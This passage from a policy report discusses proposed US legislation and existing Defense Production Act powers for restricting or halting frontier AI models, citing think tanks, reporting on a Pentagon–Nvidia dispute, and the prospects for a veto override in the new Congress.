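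The export controls on Anthropic's models have strengthened the case for a statute among people who fear abuse. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the action may have been legitimate, but objects that officials acted without clear authority from Congress and then refused to publish their framework for new models. The framework was still secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The think tank warns that under secret rules, an administration could give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other.

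A dispute over Nvidia in November made that fear more concrete. Pentagon leaders reportedly discussed using the DPA as leverage to make the company's board reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. An official said they could have used it to push more of Nvidia's production into military work, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, which relays reporting by the Washington Post. The Pentagon denies that the conversations took place, and the sources were anonymous. The Act gives nobody the power to choose a company's chief executive, but a credible threat of large rated orders might have been enough to sway the board.

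Some members of Congress want to narrow the existing powers. After the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, planned a DPA amendment to limit how agencies could treat AI companies, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026). Other groups want a new power to restrict AI models. The Center for American Progress proposes letting the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. It describes two bills, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, as early attempts at parts of this proposal. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

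Most of these proposals concern a model's release, but in the 6 p.m. scenario the model is dangerous before anyone releases it. A law for that scenario would have to cover training, copying and internal use, and bind the cloud company as well as the developer. It would also need a judge to review the order within days, because a developer can lose its lead in a two-week delay even if the government was wrong. Felstead points out that a statute requiring every developer to stop at a set level of danger would also largely remove the antitrust problem, because developers that stopped together would be obeying the law.

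The new Congress may be more willing to act. Democrats won both chambers in November, and more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety. But Trump could veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted.
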